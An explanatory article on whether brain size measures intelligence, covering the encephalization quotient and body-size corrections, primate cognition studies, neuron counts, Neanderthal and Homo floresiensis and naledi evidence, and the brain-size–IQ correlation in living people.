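# Brain size and intelligence: Neanderthals, Homo floresiensis and the correlation among living people

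## What does brain size measure, and should it be corrected for body size?

Biologists have long used brain size to compare the mental abilities of species. An adult human brain weighs about 1,350 g, more than three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and human mental abilities are far greater. Some writers on artificial intelligence cite this comparison as evidence that enlarging a system can suddenly make it more capable. But several animals have larger brains than humans do. An elephant's brain can weigh 6 kg and a sperm whale's 9.2 kg, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024). Either elephants and whales have abilities that nobody has noticed, or total brain size is the wrong quantity to compare. For about half a century, researchers have usually corrected brain size for body size, but for the past two decades a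 group of primatologists has argued that the usual correction does more harm than good.

### Measuring a brain

Researchers can weigh a dead animal's brain or scan a living animal's. Preserving fluids change the weight of a stored brain, so many comparative studies instead use endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside the skull, measured in cubic centimetres (cc). *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) converts this volume to mass by multiplying it by 1.036 grams per cc.

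Brain tissue almost never fossilizes, so the skull is nearly the only evidence of an extinct species' brain. Palaeontologists study an endocast, a physical or digital cast of the skull's interior. According to *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023), an endocast preserves the brain's size and outer shape, the imprints of blood vessels and some of the larger folds. It does not preserve cell structure, wiring or chemistry. The brain also does not fill the whole skull cavity, which holds fluid, membranes and blood vessels as well.

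Small errors in estimates of fossil brain volume are normal. Only one skull survives of *Homo floresiensis*, a small-brained human species from the Indonesian island of Flores. The Royal Society's *Tiny brained Homo floresiensis shared common ancestor with humans* (2013) reports that the usual figure for its brain volume was 400 cc until researchers at the University of Tokyo scanned the skull and obtained 426 cc. Body mass is even harder to estimate, because researchers have to infer it from limb bones or eye sockets, which often come from different individuals than the skulls used to measure brain volume.

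Even a perfectly accurate measurement of brain volume would only be a proxy for features that presumably matter more, such as the number of neurons, their connections and the division of the brain into specialised areas. Some of these increase with brain size. Schoenemann (2013), in *Hominid Brain Evolution*, cites an equation fitted to 19 mammal species which implies about 150 distinct areas in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, against about 100 in the chimpanzee's. Connections increase too, but not enough to keep the areas as directly connected to each other as in a small brain, so larger brains tend towards specialisation.

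Other features of the brain depend on how a species lives. About half of the ghost bat's neocortex (the largest part of the cortex and the one most involved in complex behaviour) processes sound. The human primary visual area is only about 60% as large as expected for a primate brain of human size, which leaves more room for other regions. Very different animals can also have brains of the same size. Mahon's example is the gorilla and the ox, whose brains each weigh about 500 g. The human brain is thus reorganised as well as bigger, and comparing volumes cannot separate the effects of reorganisation from those of size.

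### The encephalization quotient

Large animals have larger brains than small ones, but not in proportion. The brain makes up about 2% of a human body and up to 10% of a shrew's, by Mahon's figures, so a plain ratio of brain to body would rank shrews far above people. Allometry, the way one body measure changes with another, offers a better baseline. Biologists have usually described the relation between brain mass *E* and body mass *P* with a power law:

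*E* = *a* × *P*^*b*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the equation of a straight line, log *E* = log *a* + *b* log *P*, whose slope is the exponent *b*. An exponent below 1 means that brain size increases proportionally less than body size. If *b* is two-thirds, an animal ten times as heavy as another has a brain only 4.6 times as large.

The psychologist Harry Jerison, who popularised the correction for body size in 1973, argued that the brain builds a model of the world from sensory inputs, most importantly those from the surface of the body. He therefore expected brain size to grow as the two-thirds power of body volume, as surface area does. Schoenemann objects that the cross-section of the spinal cord, a fair proxy for the number of nerve fibres linking body and brain, grows much more slowly than surface area. Measurements across mammals have also tended to give a higher exponent,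 about 0.76, which matches the scaling of an animal's total energy budget and suggests that energy limits brain size. The two theories predict such similar exponents that measuring the exponent cannot show which is right.

Jerison's encephalization quotient (EQ) divides a species' actual brain mass by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body mass:

EQ = *E* / (0.12 × *P*^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

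An EQ of 1 means a mammal's brain is average for its body size. For a 65 kg person, the formula predicts a brain of 194 g, so a brain of 1,350 g has an EQ of about 7.0. The steeper line that Schoenemann uses, 0.059 × *P*^0.76, predicts 268 g for the same person, which lowers the EQ by more than a quarter, to about 5.0.

The formula assumes, as *Whatever you want* explains, that larger bodies need larger brains to run them and that "intelligence" corresponds to whatever brain mass remains. On this view, elephants and whales use most of their extra brain tissue to run their bodies. EQ ranks humans first among living mammals, with the African elephant at only 1.3, and this result did much to make it popular. But ranking humans first is a very easy test to pass, and EQ's ranking of other species is more problematic.

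In Mahon's survey, capuchin monkeys have EQs of 2.4 to 4.8, while gorillas and chimpanzees have EQs of 1.5 to 3, although most primatologists consider the apes more able. The African elephant scores level with the walrus, the camel and the squirrel. De Sousa and colleagues add the extinct dwarf elephant of Sicily, a plant-eating species whose EQ reached 5 and perhaps 7. A species' EQ rises when its body shrinks faster than its brain, even though the brain has not grown.

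### Tests against behaviour

Testing EQ properly requires a measure of cognition that works across species. Psychologists have a similar measure for people. Scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. A correlation (*r*) is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight line, and its square is the share of variance they have in common. The factor common to all the mental tests is general intelligence, or *g*. IQ estimates *g* on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread around the average) of 15 points.

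Because no such test battery existed for monkeys and apes, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, assembled one from other researchers' published experiments. They kept 30 procedures covering nine kinds of task, including using tools, remembering where food was hidden, and working out which of several crossed strings led to a reward. In one procedure, chimpanzees and macaques had to work food off a bent wire in 40 versions of the puzzle. The chimpanzees did better, so they ranked first and the macaques second. Deaner and colleagues ranked 24 genera (groups of closely related species) in this way, comparing only animals of similar background under nearly identical procedures. They then used a Bayesian statistical model to estimate each genus's hidden overall ability from its ranks. Genera differed in overall performance,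 with the great apes ahead, and no genus excelled in only one kind of task. This pattern resembles *g*, but it concerns differences between genera rather than individuals.

*Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability* (Deaner and co-workers, 2007) compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted these scores. Total brain size and total neocortex size predicted them well. The measures that controlled for body size did not, and this result held when the researchers changed their statistical assumptions. The scores had weaknesses because they were ranks drawn from old experiments, often with a handful of animals each.

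Van Schaik and colleagues later analyzed better data from a consortium called ManyPrimates, which had tested 421 animals from 41 species on a single task. An experimenter hid a reward under one of three identical cups and let the animal choose after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains chose correctly more often, but EQ did not predict performance. In the full sample, the brain-size effect fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. Among the 11 species with at least ten animals each, the effect was very strong, and EQ still had no detectable effect. Larger-brained species did better even with no delay, so the task probably measures attention as well as memory.

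Carel van Schaik is an author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent, but other researchers have reached similar results. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, primate studies have consistently found that absolute brain size, or the ratio of the neocortex to the rest of the brain, predicts cognitive ability better than relative brain size does. Nearly all of this evidence comes from primates, so it is of little help in comparing a monkey with a whale.

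### A smaller correction

EQ may correct too much for body size, so van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, looked for the right correction by comparing males and females of the same species. In many primates, males are much heavier than females and have somewhat larger brains. If the two sexes are equally intelligent, the extra brain in males must be what a larger body requires. The slope of the line from the average female to the average male then gives the exponent relating brain size to body size at equal intelligence.

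Earlier researchers had fitted lines through data from individual animals and given up, because measurement error flattened the slopes by an unknown amount. Van Schaik and colleagues reduced the error by choosing species with a large size difference between the sexes and many measured specimens, and by using only the averages. Their best estimate of the exponent was about 0.27, which means that an animal with ten times the body mass needs a brain only 1.9 times as large to be equally capable, compared with 4.6 times under Jerison's formula. The correction is so small that, among primates, estimates of the "cognitive brain" (what remains after subtracting the part that serves the body) correlate above 0.98 with total brain size.

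The method depends on the assumption that males and females of a species have equal cognitive ability, and it applies a slope found within species to comparisons between species. A single exponent also may not suit all animals. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted data on 1,504 mammal species and found that the relation between brain and body size is a curve even on logarithmic scales, and that brain size increases less with body mass in heavier mammals. Per unit of body mass, brain size changes about 44% less in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A single curve described the data better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals, such as primates or rodents.

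This curvature also undermines EQ, because a straight line overestimates the brain size expected of a very large animal and so makes its actual brain look small. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended the analysis to 4,679 species, from insects to whales. In their data the sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kg, which is well below the roughly 12 kg that a straight line predicts but slightly above the curve's prediction of about 7 kg.

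Baker and colleagues also measured slopes within 376 vertebrate species. The average was 0.41, but the slopes were shallower in larger species and close to zero in many. So 0.27 is best taken as an estimate for primates like those van Schaik and colleagues studied. Humans remain extraordinary on any of these baselines. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain mass changed on the branch leading to humans at 23 times the background rate for mammals.

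None of the critics has shown that body size is irrelevant. In *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Grand Valley State University's announcement of the 2007 results, Robert Deaner himself argued that some correction is probably necessary. Men have larger brains than women on average, yet there is no consistent sex difference in IQ, and few people believe elephants and whales are cleverer than humans. Deaner objected to controlling for body size completely. If larger primates are more intelligent, a full correction removes part of what researchers want to measure.

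*Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) supports that middle position. Brain size in primates correlated with cognition, but also with sensory abilities, motor abilities and the running of the body, and body size had a separate effect. The correlation between brain and body size therefore combines two processes, and the analysis could not determine how much each contributes. Until that is known, the choice of exponent for comparing species remains a matter of judgement. The right value is somewhere above zero and, for primates at least, probably well below two-thirds.

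### Counting neurons instead

The mild correction for body size, with an exponent of 0.27, does not rank humans above elephants. A five-tonne elephant has a 4.6 kg brain, which scales down to about 1,430 g for a human body of 65 kg, slightly more than a human's. Anyone who rejects EQ therefore needs another reason to believe that humans are more capable than elephants.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of the cells in an African elephant's brain. The brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in humans. Neurons in elephant cortex are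 large and sparse, with about 3,700 per milligram of grey matter compared with about 21,500 in humans. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex, regardless of brain or body size, may account for the human cognitive advantage.

The proposal is appealing because it counts the cells that process information instead of weighing the brain. But it rests on one elephant, and the study counted no whales. The hypothesis also became narrower. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum tracks cognitive ability, which would rank the elephant above every human. There may be good grounds for leaving out the cerebellum, and they suggest that its extra neurons serve the trunk and low-frequency communication. But they left it out in the same study that produced the elephant count, which conflicted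 with their earlier hypothesis.

Counts of human cortical neurons are also uncertain. Three studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* put the average at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, with differences of 100% or more between individuals.

Comparing humans and chimpanzees by neuron count instead of brain size makes little difference. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 28 billion neurons for the whole chimpanzee brain, about a third of the human number, which is close to the ratio of brain sizes. Nobody can count neurons in a fossil, because an endocast contains no cells. Any figure for an extinct species has to be estimated from the endocast's volume.

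### Four species compared

The table compares modern humans, Neanderthals, *H. floresiensis* and chimpanzees to show the practical effect of the exponent. The modern human brain mass of 1,350 g is at the lower end of Mahon's average range. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) gives averages of 1,410 cc and 87.6 kg for Neanderthals and a body mass of just under 30 kg for *H. floresiensis*. Because the Neanderthal body mass comes from only six estimates, the table also includes a lighter build of 75 kg. The chimpanzee values are round figures. Fossil volumes are converted to brain mass at one gram per cc, slightly less than the density of brain tissue, to allow partly for the space in the skull that the brain does not fill. The last two columns multiply each brain mass by (65/*P*)^0.27, where *P* is body mass in kilograms, to give the equivalent brain mass in a 65 kg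 body.

| Species | Brain (g) | Body (kg) | EQ | EQ as share of modern human | Brain rescaled to 65 kg (g) | Share of modern human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human | 1,350 | 65 | 7.0 | 100% | 1,350 | 100% |
| Neanderthal, lighter build | 1,410 | 75 | 6.6 | 95% | 1,357 | 100% |
| Neanderthal, average estimate | 1,410 | 87.6 | 6.0 | 86% | 1,301 | 96% |
| *H. floresiensis* | 426 | 30 | 3.7 | 53% | 525 | 39% |
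| Chimpanzee | 390 | 45 | 2.6 | 37% | 431 | 32% |

Neanderthals have an encephalization quotient (EQ) 5 to 14% lower than that of modern humans, but a milder correction for body size nearly closes the gap. The same change lowers *H. floresiensis* from 53% of the modern human value to 39%, and from 43% above the chimpanzee value to 22% above it. Converting the fossil volumes at the full 1.036 grams per cc would raise the percentages of the modern human value only to 55% and 40%. With no correction for body size, the *H. floresiensis* brain is 32% the size of a modern human's.

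Uncertainty about the body mass of *H. floresiensis* matters more. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* considers masses as low as 16 kg. At that mass, its EQ would rise to 5.6 with no change in brain size, which is 80% of the modern human value and not far below the heavier Neanderthal's. The rescaled figure would rise only to 622 g, or 46%. A steep exponent turns errors in estimating body mass, which can be large for fossils, into apparent differences in intelligence.

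*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* uses a third baseline and gets a different result. It fits a line through seven species of the genus, including *H. floresiensis*, and finds a slope of 1.27. The line predicts a brain of about 438 cc for a body of just under 30 kg, so the Flores skull looks ordinary for its body size. But a slope above 1 can hardly represent the brain tissue a body needs, because larger bodies would then need proportionally more of it. The slope shows only that species in the genus with larger bodies tended to have larger brains, so a species can fall exactly on the line and still have lost much of its ancestors' cognitive capacity.

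## What do Neanderthals and the small-brained human species show?

Extinct human species offer a rough test of brain size as a measure of ability. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, even after a mild correction for body size, so by this measure they should have been about as capable. *H. floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species from South Africa, should have been much closer to chimpanzees in ability. Extinct species can't take intelligence tests, so the evidence has to come from skulls, genes and whatever the species left behind.

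### Neanderthal brain volumes

The Neanderthal average of about 1,410 cc is slightly above the 1,349 cc that the magazine Discover gives for recent adults across 122 populations. But the Neanderthal average depends on which skulls are included. It is about 1,340 cc in a compilation going back 300,000 years and about 1,460 cc for skulls from the last ice age alone.

*Did Neandertals have large brains?* (VanSickle, Cofran and Hunt, 2020) compared virtual endocasts of 11 Neanderthals with those of 94 recent humans, 63 of them male. Neanderthal brains were significantly larger only when compared with those of women. Six of the Neanderthals had body sizes, estimated from the head of the thigh bone, within the range of larger modern people. Neanderthal brains were therefore at the large end of the recent human range but not beyond it. *Homo sapiens* skulls from the last ice age have about the same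 average volume as Neanderthal skulls of that period, so Neanderthals' slightly larger average appears only in comparisons with people of recent centuries.

Neanderthals are evidence against using brain size as a guide to ability only if they were much less capable than *H. sapiens*. Many researchers have thought they were, partly because Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans arrived in their territory. These researchers have looked for a difference in how the two species' brains were organised.

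### Eyes, bodies and the visual cortex

Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar proposed in 2013 that Neanderthals used more of their brains for seeing and controlling their bodies than *H. sapiens* did. They compared 21 Neanderthal skulls with 38 *H. sapiens* skulls and found that the Neanderthals had larger eye sockets, even after allowing for body size (Hughes, 2013, *From Neanderthal Skull to Neanderthal Brain?*). In other primates, larger eyes go with a larger visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that interprets signals from the retina. If the two species had brains of equal size, and Neanderthals needed more tissue for vision and their heavier bodies, they had less left for everything else. Pearce's team suggested that this shortfall affected social thinking, which would have kept Neanderthal groups small and made it harder for them to preserve and build on inventions.

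This is the reasoning behind the encephalization quotient, except that it sets aside brain tissue for vision as well as for the body, and it has similar weaknesses. The anthropologist Trenton Holliday objected that Neanderthals had larger faces, that larger faces have larger eye sockets, and that correcting for face size would probably remove the difference. Pearce replied that a larger socket still means a larger eye, whatever the reason. Hughes argued that a smaller brain region need not mean a missing ability, because brain regions work in widely distributed networks and people recovering from brain injuries often find other neural routes to the same behaviour. Stringer answered that the study's claim was only about a limit on group size. Even that claim depends on a chain of correlations holding in a species whose brains and social groups nobody can observe.

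### A smaller cerebellum?

Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, tried to estimate the size of individual brain regions. They averaged brain scans from 1,185 living people and used software to warp the average brain to fit inside each fossil endocast, so each region stretched or shrank with the skull around it. When they tested the method on living people, it assigned more than 88% of the volume correctly in every region except the sensorimotor cortex.

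Researchers reconstructed the brains of four Neanderthals and four early *H. sapiens*. The back of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, was larger in the Neanderthals, which fits Pearce's proposal. Total brain volume did not differ significantly, but the Neanderthal cerebellum was smaller relative to the cerebrum. The average ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum was 0.127 in Neanderthals, 0.135 in early *H. sapiens* and 0.136 in living people. The average Neanderthal cerebellum was 149 cc, as large as a living person's.

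The volumes for the individual skulls show how little data the comparison rests on.

| Skull | Species | Cerebrum (cc) | Cerebellum (cc) | Cerebellum / cerebrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 | Neanderthal | 1,304 | 182 | 0.140 |
| La Ferrassie 1 | Neanderthal | 1,268 | 166 | 0.131 |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Neanderthal | 1,159 | 140 | 0.121 |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 | Neanderthal | 912 | 106 | 0.116 |
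| Skhul 5 | Early *H. sapiens* | 1,053 | 146 | 0.139 |
| Qafzeh 9 | Early *H. sapiens* | 1,075 | 147 | 0.137 |
| Mladeč 1 | Early *H. sapiens* | 1,205 | 165 | 0.137 |
| Cro-Magnon 1 | Early *H. sapiens* | 1,208 | 156 | 0.129 |

Amud 1, a Neanderthal, has the highest ratio of all eight skulls, and La Ferrassie 1, another Neanderthal, has a higher ratio than Cro-Magnon 1. The low Neanderthal average comes mainly from the two lowest values, those of La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 and Forbes' Quarry 1. These values are not fully independent, because both skulls are incomplete and Kochiyama and colleagues used each to fill in missing parts of the other. The parts they filled in include the damaged base of the La Chapelle skull, close to where the cerebellum sits.

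Kochiyama and colleagues looked for a link between the cerebellum and cognition in test scores and brain scans from 1,095 living people. Those with a larger cerebellum for their brain size did slightly better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory. The strongest result, for attention and inhibition, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.13, so relative cerebellum size and test scores shared less than 2% of their variance. Kochiyama and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a relatively small cerebellum may have limited Neanderthals' ability to innovate and contributed to their replacement.

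### How large a gap would the anatomy predict?

Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, asked whether differences of this size are unusual. They used the same warping technique, deformation mapping, to estimate regional brain volumes in two groups of living people, one American and one Chinese. Press reports differ on the sample sizes. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* gives 100 people in each group, while GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* gives 200 people of European descent.

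In 9 of the 13 regions, the American and Chinese averages differed by more than the published averages for Neanderthals and early *H. sapiens* did. Few researchers believe that the differences between living populations reflect evolutionarily important differences in ability, and Schoenemann and colleagues argue that the same standard should apply to Neanderthals. They also calculated that Neanderthal anatomy would predict a cognitive difference of 0.14 SD or less, and 0.14 SD is about 2 IQ points. With a difference of that size, the average Neanderthal would outscore about 44% of *H. sapiens* of the time.

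The prediction is small because the correlations behind it are weak. If a brain measure correlates at 0.13 with a test score, a group one SD lower on the brain measure should score only 0.13 SD lower on the test. A rough calculation from Kochiyama's figures gives a somewhat larger gap. The average Neanderthal ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum was about 1.8 SD below the average for living people, which would predict a gap of about 0.23 SD on the attention test, or only 3 or 4 points on an IQ scale.

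Naomichi Ogihara, who co-wrote the 2018 study, accepts that the gap may have been tiny. But he told Scientific American (*Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*) that even a small average difference could matter over many generations. Small differences in growth rate do add up. If one population grows 1% faster per generation than its neighbour, the ratio of their sizes rises about 2.7-fold over 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 to 3,000 years. However, nobody has shown that a gap of 0.14 SD would produce a 1% advantage, and better clothing, larger groups or luck could also produce one. Schoenemann thinks that interbreeding absorbed the Neanderthals into a much larger *H. sapiens* population. Ogihara agrees that this played a part, so they disagree mainly about whether a small cognitive gap is also needed to explain the disappearance.

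The figure of 0.14 SD is less certain than its precision suggests. It depends on brain regions that software inferred from the inner surface of a few damaged skulls, and on correlations among living people. If everyone alive today shares some feature of brain wiring or cell structure that Neanderthals lacked, it would not show up in those correlations or in an endocast. The calculation does show that the known differences in anatomy give little reason to expect a large difference in ability.

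Researchers can look for such hidden features in living people who carry the Neanderthal version of a gene. Experiments had suggested that a change in one gene, *TKTL1*, was a major cause of differences between human and Neanderthal brains. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* found that the older version had little effect on frontal lobe shape or overall cognition in 62 carriers from the UK Biobank, a large health database. That counts against the proposed explanation, although the sample is small and the carriers' other genes are almost entirely modern. A variant's effects in living people may also differ from its effects in Neanderthals. For example, National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026) describes a Neanderthal variant associated with smaller occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, in living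 people, although Neanderthals had larger ones.

The archaeological record also gives little support for a large gap in ability. *A decorated raven bone from the Zaskalnaya VI (Kolosovskaya) Neanderthal site, Crimea* lists some of the evidence: Neanderthals attached stone points to handles, hunted dangerous animals, made fire and organised their living spaces. They also had children with modern humans, and those children had children of their own, which would be hard to explain if one of the two species had lacked language. Some archaeologists still believe that Neanderthals thought differently. But if the two species were roughly equal in ability, as most of this evidence suggests, Neanderthals are a case in which similar brain size went with similar ability.

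### *Homo floresiensis* and its tools

*H. floresiensis* is a harder case for anyone who judges intelligence by brain size. In 2003, excavators at Liang Bua, a cave on Flores, found most of the skeleton of an adult about one metre tall, now known as LB1. Its brain was 426 cc, within the chimpanzee range. The same deposits contained thousands of stone tools and bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants. Some of the bones have cut marks, so somebody butchered the animals, but it is unclear whether they hunted them or found them dead.

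The excavators first dated LB1 to about 18,000 years ago, long after modern humans had reached the region, so *H. sapiens* could have made the tools. In 2016 Thomas Sutikna and colleagues showed that the excavators had misread the layers of the cave floor. Sutikna's team redated the *H. floresiensis* bones to between about 100,000 and 60,000 years ago, and the tools they attribute to the species to between about 190,000 and 50,000 years ago. The earliest signs of modern humans at Liang Bua are about 46,000 years old.

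The new dates make *H. floresiensis* by far the most likely toolmaker. Denisovans, a group related to Neanderthals, may also have lived in the islands of Southeast Asia, but nobody has found their remains on Flores. Stone tools on the island date back about a million years. At Mata Menge, another site there, researchers found tools with the teeth and bones of similarly small hominins from about 700,000 years ago.

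Making the Flores tools required less ability than the first reports implied. The excavators described points and small blades, but later analysis found mostly simple flakes struck from cobbles and larger flakes. Hominins were making sharp flakes at least 2.6 million years ago, when their brains were generally less than half the size of a modern human's. The Flores tools therefore confirm that a hominin with a brain of roughly chimpanzee size could learn to make stone tools and use them to butcher large animals, but they do not show that it could do what Neanderthals did.

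Dean Falk, an anthropologist who studies endocasts, argued that the LB1 brain was more advanced than its size suggested. In 2005 Falk's team compared its endocast with those of apes, modern humans and extinct hominins. Its overall shape was most like that of *Homo erectus*, a larger-brained species that lived in Asia for more than a million years. But the temporal lobes, at the sides, were wide, and the frontal lobes looked enlarged at the front, in an area that helps with planning in living people. Falk concluded that evolution had reorganised the brain as well as shrinking it. This could explain how a small brain supported toolmaking, but the conclusion relies on the surface shape of a single endocast.

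Other researchers denied that LB1 belonged to a separate species. They proposed that it was a modern human with microcephaly, a condition in which the brain fails to grow normally, and later suggested Laron syndrome, a thyroid disorder and Down syndrome. But the wrist bones have a primitive shape that none of these conditions produces, and the jaw, teeth and limb bones of other individuals at Liang Bua show that LB1 was not a single abnormal person. The Mata Menge fossils are also several hundred thousand years older than *H. sapiens*. Most specialists now accept *H. floresiensis* as a species.

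Many researchers think *H. floresiensis* descended from *H. erectus* and became smaller on Flores, as large mammals often do on islands where food is limited and predators are few. Early *H. erectus* on nearby Java had a brain of about 860 cc. If it weighed about 55 kg and its descendants weighed 30 kg, the primate exponent of 0.27 would predict a brain of about 730 cc, and Jerison's two-thirds power would predict about 570 cc. The actual brain is far smaller than either, so the lineage would have lost much more brain tissue than its smaller body can explain. Extinct dwarf hippos on Madagascar are a partial parallel, since their brains were up to 30% smaller than expected for their reduced body size.

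If that account is right, brain volume fell by half while toolmaking continued on the island. Either simple toolmaking needs much less than 860 cc, or changes in the brain's organisation made up for part of the loss. Some researchers instead think the species descended from an earlier African hominin with a smaller brain, in which case its brain may have shrunk only modestly. No fossils from the earliest occupation of Flores have been found to settle the question.

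### *Homo naledi* and the burial dispute

*H. naledi* comes from the Rising Star cave system in South Africa, where a team under the palaeoanthropologist Lee Berger began excavating in 2013. Its brain volume ranged from 465 to 610 cc. The bones are about 240,000 to 335,000 years old, so the species was alive when *H. sapiens* was emerging elsewhere in Africa. Its endocasts show some frontal-lobe features that are found in larger-brained humans but not in chimpanzees or early hominins.

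Nobody has found stone tools in secure association with *H. naledi*, so the evidence that it used them is indirect. It had a long, strong thumb and a wrist suited to gripping objects firmly, although its curved fingers also suggest climbing. Fairly sophisticated stone tools were being made in southern Africa when *H. naledi* lived there, and some researchers have suggested that it made some of them. But having hands capable of making tools doesn't prove that it did, and *H. sapiens* or a close relative could have made the tools in the region.

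Berger's team has made much stronger claims about how *H. naledi* treated its dead. In 2023 the team reported in the journal *eLife* that the species had dug shallow pits in the cave floor, placed bodies in them and covered them with soil. The reviewers, whose comments *eLife* publishes alongside the paper, found the evidence inadequate. The team added more analyses, and the journal published the final version in 2025, but the reviewers disagreed about whether it established deliberate burial.

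In a published critique of the 2023 version, María Martinón-Torres and colleagues argued that the team had not ruled out natural explanations, such as bodies decaying on the cave floor before sediment moved and covered them. Kimberly Foecke and colleagues published a reanalysis of that version's chemical data and found no clear difference between the soil in the supposed graves and the soil around them. The final version contains more evidence than these critics had seen, but the burial interpretation is still contested.

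*Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* treats the finds as evidence that such behaviour was not exclusive to large-brained humans. It also accepts that larger brains generally evolved because they allowed more complex behaviour. Brain tissue takes so much energy to grow and maintain that natural selection would not have favoured more of it without some benefit. The paper therefore claims only that a small brain was enough for one kind of complex behaviour, and this claim depends on the disputed burials.

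### From artefacts to ability

A stone tool or a grave shows only the minimum ability of its maker. If *H. floresiensis* made the Liang Bua flakes, it could find suitable stone, strike it at a useful angle and probably learn the technique from others. The flakes don't show the hardest problem it could have solved. Making simple flakes and digging shallow graves are both fairly easy, so two species that could do these things may still have differed greatly in their ability to do harder ones.

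Missing artefacts are equally hard to interpret. Wood, hide and fibre rarely survive, and a small, scattered population may invent little and forget much of what it learns, however clever its members are. Two of the early *H. sapiens* in Kochiyama's sample, Skhul 5 and Qafzeh 9, lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago and used stone tools much like those of Neanderthals. An archaeologist would struggle to tell the two species apart from the tools alone, yet the descendants of early *H. sapiens* later built cities. Early *H. sapiens* already had brains as large as those of people today, so much of what happened later must reflect accumulated culture or changes in the brain other than size.

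Comparisons between living species are also hard to interpret. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026) points out that small-brained lemurs have matched larger-brained monkeys and apes on many physical and social tasks, even though other studies find that total brain size predicts performance. It is unclear how well such tests measure what animals can do in the wild, and extinct species can't be tested at all. The tools of *H. floresiensis*, and the burials of *H. naledi* if they are real, would show that some human abilities can exist in a brain of 400 to 600 cc. They would not show that either species matched Neanderthals or modern humans in general ability.

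## How closely does brain size track intelligence among living people?

People with larger brains score higher on intelligence tests on average, but the correlation is only about 0.24, so brain size is a poor guide to any one person's IQ. Researchers can measure this link directly in living people with brain scans and intelligence tests, whereas for extinct humans they have to infer it from skulls and tools. They still disagree about how much stronger the measured correlation would be with better tests, and about how much of it is causal.

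### Falling estimates

Early researchers had to use head size as a substitute for brain size. *Beyond a bigger brain* (Ritchie et al., 2015) reports that Karl Pearson estimated head size accounted for about 1% of the variation in educational attainment, and thought it "absolutely idle" to predict anyone's ability from it.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) later let researchers measure the brain itself. In 1991 Lee Willerman's team published the first MRI study of brain size and intelligence. Other researchers usually cite it for a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students, but *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.51 for the 20 men only and 0.33 for the 20 women. Even if the 0.51 came from all 40 students, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.71, so the true correlation could have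 been modest or very strong.

Estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence fell as researchers tested more people. In 2005 Michael McDaniel pooled 37 samples with 1,530 people and found a correlation of 0.33, or 0.29 before correcting for the narrow range of IQs in some samples. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig's team pooled 88 studies with about 8,000 people and found 0.24. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) then analysed 13,608 adults from the UK Biobank, more people than all the earlier studies combined, and found a correlation of 0.19 after controlling for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry.

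Publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished, explains part of the fall. It has the largest effect when studies are small. With 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.24, a study of that size will find a significant correlation only about a third of the time, and will overestimate the true value whenever it does. For the 2015 analysis, Pietschnig's team also collected results that other researchers had never published. These correlations averaged 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the published ones.

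### Better tests, stronger correlations

Nave's team avoided publication bias by registering its analysis plan in advance, but it had to rely on a crude test that gave participants two minutes to answer up to 13 questions. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) explain in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that a score on any single test reflects general intelligence, skill at that type of task and whether the person was having a good day. When people took Nave's test again, their two scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69.

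Random error of this kind weakens a test's correlations with other measures. The usual correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which here is the correlation between people's scores the first and second time they take it. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.19 becomes 0.19 / √0.60, or about 0.25.

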